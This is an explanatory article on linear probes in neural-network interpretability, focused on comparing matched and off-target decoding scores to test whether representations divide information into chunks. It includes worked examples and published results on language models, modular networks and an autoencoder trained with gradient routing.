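# Linear Probes as a Test of Encoded Structure: Comparing Matched and Off-Target Decoding

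## What is a linear probe, and what is it meant to show?

A linear probe is a small statistical model, either a linear regression or a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. If the probe also predicts accurately on inputs it wasn't trained on, the network's internal activity contains information about the property, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. Probes are among the most widely used tools in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers have used them to look for the coordinates of cities in language models and for the state of the board in networks trained on records of Othello games.

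Researchers sometimes use probes to test where a network encodes a property, as well as whether it does. They may suspect, for example, that one part of the network's activity encodes an object's position and another part encodes its size. They can test this by training separate probes on each part and comparing how well the probes for each part predict position and size.

### Representations, chunks and target variables

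For a given input, each layer of a network produces a list of d numbers, the vector h, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and has one vector for each token position at every layer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this vector as a running sum to which each component of the network adds its output. In Meta's Llama-2 language models, d is between 4,096 and 8,192, depending on the size of the model.

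A chunk is a fixed part of a representation. The simplest kind is a block of coordinates, such as the first 64 out of 512. A chunk can also be a subspace, which is a set of directions. The experimenter multiplies h by a fixed matrix with only a few rows, so each number in the chunk is a weighted sum of many coordinates. Subspaces are useful because single coordinates often respond to several unrelated things. A chunk can also be the output of one module, such as an attention head, which moves information between token positions, or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. It can also be the whole vector at one token position. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed Llama-2 the names of 39,585 places and kept the vector at the last token of each name.

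The target variable is the property of the input that the probe predicts. It may be a number, such as a latitude, or a category, such as a part of speech. Either way, the researcher needs labelled examples, each pairing an input with the variable's true value.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

The probe itself is one line:

ŷ = Wh + b

Here h is the chunk, W is a matrix of weights, b is a constant offset and ŷ is the prediction. For a categorical target, the same formula gives one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The network's own weights stay frozen, so training the probe changes only W and b.

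Thousands of coordinates give even a linear probe room to memorise its training examples. Researchers therefore usually add a ridge penalty, which charges the probe for large weights. The fitting procedure minimises

Σ ‖y − (Wh + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To choose λ, Gurnee and Tegmark used cross-validation within the training set: leave some examples out, fit on the rest, and keep the λ that best predicts the examples left out. They then scored the finished probe on held-out data, meaning examples that had served neither to fit the weights nor to choose λ.

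For numerical targets the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

with ȳ the mean of the true values. Suppose four held-out images show an object at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 5, so R² is 0.9. Predicting the mean every time gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

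When a probe predicts categories, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out inputs that it labels correctly. A probe that labels the colour of 90 objects out of 100 correctly has an accuracy of 0.9. When there are only two classes, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two red objects score 0.9 and 0.4 and two objects of other colours score 0.6 and 0.1, the red object has the higher score in three of the four pairs of one red and one non-red object, so the AUROC is 0.75.

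Each of these scores should be reported with its chance level, the score achievable without any information from the representation. Chance is about 0 for R² and 0.5 for AUROC, while for accuracy it depends on the labels. Two equally common classes give 0.5, but if 90 of the 100 objects above are red, answering "red" every time gives 0.9, so a probe with an accuracy of 0.9 is no better than chance.

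Chance is a weak baseline, though. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two more reference points. The floor is what a declared set of simple inputs already predicts, and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the full input. The floor can be high. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predicted the coordinates of places from Llama-2 with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on the same names with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it, and obtained 0.50 to 0.59. The language model did clearly better, but word associations alone accounted for at least half of the variance.

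A probe's score on held-out data can also mislead if those data come from the same source as the training data, because both sets share the same accidental patterns. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper about networks that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the target object's position, trained on data in which a red mug was the only target. The probe may only be tracking the red mug, and it will score just as well on held-out scenes with the same mug.

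### Why the probe is linear

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they found that the probe's error in classifying images fell almost without interruption, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block of layers.

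That result is possible because each layer can put information about the image into a more convenient format, even though it can only keep or lose what earlier layers passed on. Alain and Bengio explained this with a photograph of a lion printed next to the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person can spot the lion in time to run only from the picture. A linear classifier is a reasonable gauge of convenience because it can do so little processing itself.

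The more a probe can compute, the less its success shows about the network. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) compares a linear probe with 513 adjustable parameters to a small nonlinear one with about 32,900, both applied to one audio model's 512-number representation. Barez and colleagues point out that when a probe of the larger, nonlinear kind succeeds, either the network represents the property in a complicated form or the probe has computed it from other information. Control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary, give some measure of how much a probe can learn by itself.

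Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. That seems right for measuring the amount of information, but such a probe is the wrong tool for studying how that information is formatted.

A linear probe can also add information of its own. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a hypothetical network that holds no map, only a yes-or-no direction for each country. A linear probe could multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude, add up the results and place every city at the centre of its country. The geography would then be in the probe's weights, learned from the labels. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries from training, the probes did markedly worse on those countries than on familiar ones, but still much better than chance. The two researchers took this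 as weak evidence that the model contributes some of the geometry.

The preference for linear probes also rests on the linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture that networks represent concepts as directions in their representation space. If so, projecting a representation onto the right direction gives the strength of the concept. The strong version of the hypothesis says this is true of all the concepts a network uses, while the weak version says it is true of only some.

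Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version claims only that "some" concepts are represented linearly, so no single failure can refute it. Lee and colleagues recommend stating the hypothesis for one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset at a time, which is also the scope of the evidence a probe score provides.

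### Encoded, linearly decodable, used

Researchers often write that a network "represents" a variable when a probe for it scores highly. That word conflates three claims. A variable is *encoded* in a chunk if the chunk carries information about it in any form. It is *linearly decodable* if a linear probe can predict it from the chunk on held-out data. It is *used* if changing that information in the chunk changes the network's behavior in the way we would expect from the variable's meaning. A high held-out score shows that the variable is linearly decodable, and therefore encoded, but not that it is used.

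*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a chunk encodes a quantity that a linear probe cannot predict. Let M be an object's horizontal position measured from the centre of the image, as often to the left as to the right, and let the chunk contain only M². The chunk encodes M because it determines the object's distance from the centre. But M² is the same at equal distances to the left and right, so the best linear prediction is always the centre, with an R² of 0. No probe of any kind could recover which side the object is on, because squaring removes the sign of M.

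A linear probe can do badly on a real network even when the network contains all the information the probe needs. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on Othello moves. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, although earlier nonlinear probes had recovered the board. When the same kind of probe had to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. A piece's colour can be worked out from whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is, but combining those two facts takes more than a weighted sum.

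A probe can decode information that a network doesn't use. Suppose a chunk contains two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and the network's output depends only on the sign of Z. A probe can predict M perfectly even though M has no effect on the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something close to this in an image network they had trained to count objects. In its final layers, probes on the vectors at the objects' positions gave the count with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet swapping in vectors from an image with a different count no longer changed the network's answer. They studied only one model and 20 pairs of images, which is enough to show that this can happen but too little to establish a general rule. Neuroscientists have found the same problem in the brain. According to Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs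 a Logic of Inference*, the category of a seen object can be decoded from much of the human visual system, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it.

### Why one high score cannot show a division

Even a perfect probe score does not show how a representation is laid out. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) built small networks whose inputs depended on two known variables. In every version, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly if the network was wide enough. They then ran the regression in reverse, predicting the representation from the variables. The two variables accounted for 99 per cent of the representation's variance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, 78 per cent in networks trained without the penalty, and about 20 per cent in networks with random weights, although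 the probe score was practically the same in all three.

A probe's score also doesn't show which part of the vector carries which information. Gurnee and Tegmark got an R² of 0.91 from a probe on the whole vector at the last token. They could have gotten that score whether latitude occupied a small block of the vector or was spread over every coordinate and mixed with the model's other information about the place.

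Restricting the probe to the suspected chunk does not settle the matter, as a toy case makes plain. Take two networks with four units each, and inputs in which an object's position x and its size s vary independently. In network A, units 1 and 2 contain x and 2x, while units 3 and 4 contain s and 2s. In network B, units 1 and 2 contain x + s and x − s, while units 3 and 4 contain x + 2s and 2x − s. Network A is neatly divided and network B is not divided at all. With enough data and a negligible ridge penalty, linear probes would give these values of R²:

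| Probe | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Position from all four units | 1 | 1 |
| Position from units 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Size from units 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |

In network B, half the sum of units 1 and 2 is the position and half their difference is the size, so the chunk containing these units predicts both variables perfectly. Only the last row distinguishes the two networks, and it pairs a chunk with a variable that the chunk should not predict if the representation is divided. Evidence for division must therefore include both a matched score, from the chunk that should carry the variable, and an off-target score, from a chunk that should not.

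## How is a matched versus off-target comparison carried out?

Researchers train a separate linear probe for every combination of chunk and target variable. They enter the held-out scores in a table called the decoding matrix, with one row per chunk and one column per variable. If they list the chunks and variables in matching order, the matched scores lie on the diagonal and the off-target scores fill the other entries. A gap is a matched score minus a comparable off-target score.

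### Filling the decoding matrix

The researcher fixes the chunks and the variable each one should carry before looking at any scores. Four chunks can be paired with four variables in 24 ways, and choosing the best pairing after seeing the scores can make the diagonal stand out even in a network that has no such division.

Sometimes the network's wiring determines which information each chunk is paired with. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained networks made of two modules of 100 units each. The number of connections from each module to the other ranged from one to all 10,000. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, depending on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). The modules are the chunks, and each should encode the digit it received.

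The pairing can also come from how the data were generated. Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026), in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*, generated artificial speech from three resonant frequencies. The vowel accounted for 76 and 81 per cent of the variance in the first two but 8 per cent in the third, which varied mainly with the speaker. Their network had a separate subspace for each frequency component of the sound, so they could predict which subspaces would encode the vowel and which the speaker.

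Without such a guide, researchers may have to find the chunks with the labels themselves. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes one method, which fits a single regression from the representation to all the variables, then takes the directions in the weights for each variable as that variable's subspace. A chunk defined this way will predict its own variable well on the examples that defined it, so the test must use other examples. The subspaces may also overlap, because a regression can predict every variable accurately even when they do.

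Next, the researcher splits the labelled examples into training and held-out sets. All the probes should use the same split, so that differences between their results don't come from differences in the examples. The split also has to keep related inputs together. Ziogas and colleagues tried to predict the stage of ALS, a motor neurone disease, from patients' speech. Each patient had only one stage, so recognising a patient from the training set was enough to predict the stage. When the same patients appeared in the training and test sets, accuracy with their network reached 0.86. When they held out whole patients, it fell to about the level of always guessing the most common stage.

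The researcher then trains a new probe for every entry in the matrix rather than reusing the network's own output layer. In Béna and Goodman's networks, that layer had been trained to apply a parity rule, so its outputs couldn't show how well a module identified a particular digit. Béna and Goodman therefore froze the rest of the network and retrained the output weights from scratch, once for each module and digit.

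A new output layer with access to all 100 units performed very well even when the module's internal weights were random, because the units carried so much of the original image. Béna and Goodman therefore inserted a layer of only five units before the output and trained their probes on that layer.

Other researchers fill similar tables with different chunks and scores. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, trained networks on formulas built from small functions, then used ridge probes to predict each small function's output from each hidden layer, so their chunks are whole layers. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, used small nonlinear probes, scored by AUROC, to fill what they call a purity matrix. They compared it with an oracle matrix computed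 from the true labels alone.

### Three meanings of "off-target"

An off-target score can come from training a new probe for the same variable on another chunk. The labels, their noise and the chance level are then identical, so the variable is equally hard to predict in both cases. But a wider chunk might score higher just because of its size. One with 512 coordinates can hold more information than one with 64, and it gives the probe more weights to fit.

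Training a new probe for another variable on the same chunk has the opposite trade-off, because the chunk's capacity is fixed but the variables may differ in difficulty. For example, whether an object is left or right of centre may be easy to predict from almost any part of a network, while its exact angle may be hard to predict from every part. A high score for the first and a low score for the second would then show little about what this chunk specialises in.

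The third option is to apply the matched probe, unchanged, to another chunk. The probe can fail there merely because the chunks use different coordinates. Suppose chunk 1 contains a single number, x, and chunk 2 contains −x, where x averages zero. A probe trained to predict x from chunk 1 copies its input. On chunk 2 it gets every sign wrong, and since every error is 2x, R² is 1 − 4 = −3. A new probe trained on chunk 2 would have an R² of 1. If the chunks have different numbers of coordinates, the old probe can't run on the other chunk.

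Reusing a probe makes sense when the chunks share a coordinate system, as the vectors at two token positions in the same layer may. Success at both positions is much more informative than failure at one, because it shows that the positions hold the variable in the same format. Training a separate probe at each position couldn't establish this.

Two related tests avoid the coordinate problem because they apply the probe only to the part of the representation it was trained on. In one, Kutluozen and colleagues train a probe under one condition and apply it to the same representation under another, reasoning that the probe should lose little accuracy if the representation is linear.

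Ziogas and colleagues instead take two short slices of speech that differ in only one variable, replace one subspace of the first slice's representation with the corresponding subspace from the second, and apply a fixed probe to the whole representation. The score is the share of cases in which the prediction changes to the second slice's value. Because any exchange disturbs the representation somewhat, they subtract the share they get when the replacement comes from a control slice with the same labels as the first.

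The decoding matrix contains only scores from new probes. Comparisons down a column keep the variable the same, and comparisons along a row keep the chunk the same.

### Gaps, interaction and the specialization index

Suppose the hypothesis pairs chunk 1 with variable A, an object's position, and chunk 2 with variable B, its size. The probes give these held-out values of R²:

| | A | B | Row gap |
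|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Chunk 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Column gap | 0.45 | 0.34 | |

A row gap is the matched score minus the other score in its row, and a column gap is the same subtraction within a column. All four gaps are positive, as the hypothesis predicts.

Chunk 1 has the larger row gap because A scores higher than B overall, by 0.115 when averaged over the two chunks. This widens the gap for chunk 1, where A is the matched variable, and narrows it for chunk 2, where A is off-target. Subtracting 0.115 from the first gap and adding it to the second makes both 0.395, so the larger gap is not evidence that chunk 1 is more specialised.

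The interaction makes this correction automatically. It is the sum of the diagonal minus the sum of the off-diagonal entries:

(0.81 + 0.64) − (0.36 + 0.30) = 0.79

If A were easier to predict from both chunks by a further 0.10, the row gaps would change to 0.61 and 0.18, but the interaction would still be 0.79. It would also be 0.79 if chunk 1 scored 0.10 higher on both variables. The interaction is protected only against differences that add the same amount to both scores for a variable or a chunk. If noise in B's labels halved both of B's scores, the interaction would fall to 0.62.

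The interaction can also be positive when one of the predictions fails. Suppose chunk 1 scores 0.9 on A and 0.8 on B, while chunk 2 scores 0.3 on A and 0.6 on B. The interaction is 0.4, but B is easier to decode from chunk 1 than from chunk 2, which should carry it. Researchers should therefore report the whole matrix as well as any summary.

With more than two chunks or variables, researchers must also choose whether to subtract the average off-target score or the highest one from the matched score. The average can hide a single chunk that predicts the variable almost as well as the matched chunk. Subtracting the highest score avoids this problem and seems better when the claim is that no other chunk carries the variable.

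Béna and Goodman use a relative measure, the specialization index I = (M − O)/(M + O), where M is a chunk's matched score and O is the same chunk's off-target score. The index is 1 if the chunk scores only on its own variable, 0 if it scores equally on both and −1 if it scores only on the other. In the example, it is 0.51/1.11 = 0.46 for chunk 1 and 0.28/1.00 = 0.28 for chunk 2.

Dividing by the sum has drawbacks. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 give an index of 0.33, higher than chunk 2's, though neither variable can be decoded usefully. The stated range also assumes that scores can't be negative, but R² can be, and a matched score of 0.5 with an off-target score of −0.1 gives an index of 1.5. Accuracy can't be negative, but its chance level also distorts the index.

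The index can also be computed from measures other than probing. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) uses three measures of specialisation: probing, the loss of performance after disabling a module, and the correlation between a module's states when one digit stays fixed and the other varies. Agreement between such different measures is better evidence of specialisation than a high index from one of them.

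### DCI and SAP

Similar tables are common in research on disentanglement, which aims for representations in which different coordinates track different properties of the data. Two of the field's scores, SAP and DCI, summarize such a table in one or a few numbers.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) introduced Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. They fit a straight line to predict each variable from each coordinate and record its R². For each variable, they subtract the second-highest R² from the highest, then average these differences across variables. They fit and score each line on the same test examples, which does little harm because each line has only a slope and an intercept to fit.

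Treating the two chunks above as coordinates gives a SAP of (0.45 + 0.34)/2 = 0.395. This is half the interaction only because the highest score in each column is the matched one. SAP does not depend on the hypothesised pairing of chunks with variables. If chunk 1 scored 0.9 on both variables and chunk 2 scored 0.1 on both, SAP would be 0.8 and the interaction would be 0.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a high SAP doesn't rule out one coordinate capturing several variables, and that SAP can be low for a well-divided representation if several coordinates share one variable. Their remedy is to group correlated coordinates and score the groups, which amounts to using chunks.

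DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train one model per variable on the whole representation and then measure how much each coordinate contributes to the prediction. One of their models is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. With all quantities scaled to the same variance, the importance Rᵢⱼ of coordinate i for variable j is the absolute value of its weight. For K variables, the disentanglement of coordinate i is

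Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

The disentanglement score Dᵢ is 1 minus the entropy of coordinate i's importances, where entropy measures how evenly they are spread across variables. Dᵢ is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one variable and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score averages Dᵢ across coordinates, giving more weight to the more important ones. Completeness applies the same calculation to each variable's importances across coordinates, to measure whether a single coordinate captures that variable. Informativeness is the prediction error.

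DCI can miss duplication that an off-target probe would find, because it measures each coordinate's importance in a joint model instead of scoring a separate probe on each coordinate. Suppose coordinate 1 is an exact copy of A and coordinate 2 is a slightly noisy copy. Separate probes predict A well from either coordinate, so the column gap is small. A lasso trained on both coordinates puts almost all its weight on coordinate 1, so the importance matrix shows A only there.

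Ziogas and colleagues adapt DCI to chunks by replacing the importances with separate probes' scores, and they call the result selectivity. Applied to the matrix above, their formula gives 0.16 for chunk 1 and 0.06 for chunk 2, much lower than the specialization indices. With two variables, selectivity depends only on the absolute value of the index. An index of −0.46 would also give 0.16, so a chunk that specializes in the wrong variable scores as high as one that specializes equally in the right variable. To judge whether a selectivity is high, they compare it with the values from 20 random divisions of the same coordinates into equally large groups.

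With more variables, entropy can even rank coordinates in the opposite order from gaps. With four variables, a coordinate with importance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a disentanglement of 0.32, while one with shares of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 has 0.56. Yet the first has the larger gap between its top two shares, 0.6 compared with 0.4. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that a coordinate deserves a high score if, like the first one here, it reflects one variable well and all the others equally poorly. For a claim about matched and off-target decoding, the gap is the more direct measure.

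DCI values also depend on the model that makes the predictions. Eastwood and Williams tested a β-VAE, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, on pictures of a teapot with varying pose and colour. Its disentanglement score was 0.66 with the lasso and 0.90 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses another tree-based method, with 10,000 training and 5,000 test points. Scores from tree-based methods can't be used in place of linear probe scores. *DCI-ES* (2022) adds that measuring informativeness requires a model with enough capacity to extract everything the representation contains, so ease of extraction needs a separate measure.

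Another disadvantage of single coordinates is that they are sensitive to rotation. Eastwood and Williams note that for some data, a network can recover the variables only up to an arbitrary rotation, which mixes them across coordinates. Disentanglement and completeness then lose their meaning, although informativeness doesn't. Chunks are less sensitive to rotation, because rotating the coordinates within a chunk leaves a ridge probe's predictions unchanged. Only a rotation that mixes different chunks can change the decoding matrix.

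### From a gap to encoded structure

If a real network produced the example matrix, the natural conclusion would be that it encodes position mainly in chunk 1 and size mainly in chunk 2. The gaps support that conclusion only together with several premises:

1. The matched probes read the variables from the chunks. They haven't memorised the labels or computed the variables from other information.
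2. The network learned the structure. The same architecture with random weights wouldn't give similar scores and gaps.
3. The off-target scores reflect how the network arranges information, and not merely a correlation between position and size in the data. If large objects tend to appear on the left, a chunk that contains only position will also predict size.
4. A low off-target score means that the chunk carries little information about the variable. It doesn't just mean that the information is in a form a linear probe can't read.
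5. The scores are comparable, and the gaps are larger than differences in chunk size, variable difficulty or the choice of examples would produce.

These premises concern what the network encodes. The stronger claim that the network uses this structure requires a sixth premise, that changing the information about position in chunk 1 changes the network's behaviour as a change in position should, and likewise for size in chunk 2. To test for use, Zhou and colleagues intervene on the network's internal activity in addition to using probes.

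## What have such comparisons found?

Published gaps between matched and off-target decoding range from more than 40 percentage points to less than two. The size of the gap alone is a poor guide to how a network arranges information. In the study with the largest gap, a network with random weights scores only about 10 points below the trained one on the matched chunk. In another study, off-target decoding fails completely, but simple arithmetic shows it would have failed in any network.

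### Objects and characters in a text

When a text describes objects that change, a language model may encode each object's current state at the words that mention the object, or it may spread that information over the whole text. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested this in BART and T5. In both models' encoders, each token's vector can include information from later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the vectors at an object's first mention can reflect what happens to it afterwards.

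Alchemy, one of Li and colleagues' datasets, consists of texts that list the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The target variable is a beaker's final contents. For the matched score, Li and colleagues averaged the vectors at the words that introduce the beaker, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and trained a linear probe on the average. The probe gave the right contents for 75.0 per cent of beakers with BART and 75.5 per cent with T5. For the off-target scores, they trained probes on single tokens from the descriptions of other beakers. These probes scored barely above the 32.4 per cent achieved by always guessing the most frequent final contents.

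Much of this gap may arise because the matched words state the beaker's initial contents, not because the models follow the instructions. In 62.7 per cent of cases, a beaker ends up with the contents it started with. A transformer with random weights, probed at the same words, scored 64.9 per cent, so training accounts for only about 10 points of the matched score. Those 10 points are enough to support the conclusion that the trained models encode something about the final state that the wording alone doesn't provide. Showing that training also widened the gap would require off-target scores from the random network too.

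In their other dataset the gap nearly disappears. It consists of records of play in TextWorld, a text adventure game, and the probe must label statements about objects (the door is locked, the key is in the chest) as true, false or unknown. It gets credit for an object or pair of objects only if it labels every statement about it correctly. Li and colleagues re-paired the objects at random and predicted, for example, whether the chest was open from the words that mentioned the key. They restricted both scores to cases in which the text mentioned both objects:

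| | Matched (%) | Off-target (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 91.3 | 88.9 | 2.4 |
| T5 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 1.4 |

Guessing the most frequent state gives 81.8 per cent on the full test set, which leaves little room for a gap between matched and off-target scores. But decoding from the wrong object's mentions still beats guessing by about 7 points with BART and 11 with T5, compared with 9.5 and 13 for matched decoding. These figures are rough because the guessing score comes from a larger set of objects.

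Li and colleagues concluded that an object's state is roughly localised in its own mentions, to a degree that depends on the data and the model. That seems right for Alchemy, but the TextWorld scores fit better with information spread across the text. The researchers likened their off-target probes to control tasks. But control tasks use arbitrary labels, and the state of a key may well be informative about the chest it came from. The researchers also found that replacing some of the vectors changed the text the models wrote.

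Most language models read only from left to right, so the vector at an object's first mention can't reflect later events. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for information about those events at the end of the text instead. They gave CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on computer code, descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by operations that added, removed or moved objects. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They probed the vector at the final "the" and varied the target variable.

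The matched probes predicted whether each of 100 possible objects was in the box the sentence asked about. The off-target probes predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each object. For objects the text mentioned, the matched probes reached an accuracy of nearly 0.9, with chance at about 0.5, while the off-target probes stayed below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. These raw scores aren't comparable because choosing among eight answers is harder than choosing between two. One way to adjust for this is to subtract chance from each accuracy and divide by the distance from chance to 1. The gap is still large after this adjustment, at about 0.8 for the matched probes and at most 0.2 for the off-target ones.

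To test whether the low off-target score meant that the final vector carries little information about the rest of the text, Tang and colleagues trained a third set of probes to predict whether the text had mentioned each object at all. These probes were highly accurate, so the vector does carry information about which objects were mentioned, but not in a form that sorts them by box. Probes also failed to recover the updated contents of the affected boxes from the phrases that describe the operations. The researchers concluded that the model keeps no running record of all the boxes and gathers the relevant information only once the text makes clear which box is in question. However, the probes show only that no such record is linearly decodable at the positions tested.

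Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, came closer to filling a whole decoding matrix. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. The chunks were the vectors from a middle layer of the language model Qwen3-32B at each prompt's 32 full stops. For each full stop, they trained a separate linear probe for every character described up to that point, for a total of 144 probes.

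A character's trait was almost perfectly decodable from that character's own sentences and strongly decodable from the next character's sentences. Accuracy dropped quickly for characters further back, except for the first one in the list, whose trait remained decodable much later. Accuracy averaged 50.3 per cent over all 144 probes, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing among 15 equally common traits. A researcher who had measured off-target accuracy only on distant characters would have found a large gap and missed that the trait was also decodable from the next character's sentences.

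The copy has a different format from the original. Bogdan and Lindsey also trained a few linear classifiers shared across all positions, along with a component that learned which classifier to apply at each position. Accuracy was 29.7 per cent with one classifier, 47.0 per cent with two and 56.3 per cent with four. One of the four specialised in the current character and another in the preceding one, and their weights were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11). A probe trained on a character's own sentences would therefore probably fail to decode that character's trait from the next character's sentences, even though the trait is encoded there.

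The separate probes and the shared classifiers gave similar patterns, so the result doesn't depend on the more complicated method. The researchers also tested on whole prompts held out of training, and they found comparable gains from additional classifiers in two other models. Exchanging vectors between prompts showed that Qwen3-32B used the copy to work out who came after whom, but not to answer questions such as who the tall character was.

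### Modules joined by few connections

Béna and Goodman chose how many connections joined their two modules, each of which received a handwritten digit. They wanted to know how sparse the connections had to be before each module specialised in the digit it received. By contrast, nothing in a language model's architecture forces it to keep information about different objects separate.

They described the wiring with a standard measure of modularity, Q, which compares the connections within modules to the number expected if the wiring were random. If p is the share of possible connections between the modules that actually exist, then for their networks

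Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The modularity measure Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between modules disappear. The probes' specialization index began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remain. At a Q of 0.35, with about 1,800 connections each way, the wiring still looks strongly modular, but the modules showed little or no specialization.

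Béna and Goodman added the five-unit layer because probes on all 100 units succeed even in an untrained module. But training on the main task determines what reaches the five units, so a low off-target score shows only that a module doesn't pass the other digit's identity towards the output, though the 100 units might still contain it.

Their measure of the correlation between a module's states partly fills this gap because it uses the 100 units directly. It also began to rise only once Q exceeded 0.49. A third measure counts how many of the weights in each module are among the 5 per cent of the network's weights most useful for identifying a digit. It rose gradually from the start, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4.

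The choice of digit pairs also limits how high the index can go. Béna and Goodman left out pairs of identical digits and pairs in which the second digit is one more than the first (counting 0 as one more than 9). Anyone who knows one digit can thus narrow the other down to eight values, so a module that receives no information from its neighbour could still allow an off-target accuracy of 1/8. With a perfect matched score, the index would be

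(1 − 1/8) / (1 + 1/8) ≈ 0.78

The task also requires the modules to exchange whether their digits are odd or even. That information narrows the other digit to four values, which allows an off-target accuracy of 1/4 and lowers the index to 0.6. A module with an index of 0.6 may therefore be as specialised as the task permits. This limit affects the height of the curve but not the sparsity at which it starts to rise.

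An index near 0 can mean that a module identifies both digits well or that it identifies neither. The researchers checked the raw scores to rule out the second case, confirmed that all the networks performed well on the main task, and repeated each condition ten times. They concluded that moderately modular wiring, in a brain or an artificial network, is not evidence of specialised function. They added that specialisation might have appeared so late because their task requires only one bit to cross between modules. A task that requires more communication could have a different threshold.

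### An image code split in half

A training method can impose a division that sparse wiring only encourages. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on images of handwritten digits. The network's encoder compresses each image into a code of 32 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that code. Training normally adjusts the whole encoder to reduce the error on each image. With gradient routing, the error on digits 0 to 4 could adjust the encoder only through the top half of the code, and the error on digits 5 to 9 only through the bottom half.

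They also added an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the numbers in the code and so pushes the encoder to leave out unnecessary information. A second penalty discourages correlations between the two halves.

To test the division, Cloud and colleagues trained a separate decoder on each half to reconstruct all ten digits, without letting this training change the code. These decoders have three layers and are not linear, so they can extract information that a linear probe would miss. The score is the average absolute error per pixel, which means that lower is better and that the gap is the off-target error minus the matched one. For the bottom half, the averages over 20 runs were:

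| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 5–9 (matched) | Error on 0–4 (off-target) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing and both penalties | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Routing and L1 penalty only | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| No routing, no penalties | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Digits 5–9 only, L1 penalty, no routing | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
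| Digits 5–9 only, no penalties, no routing | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

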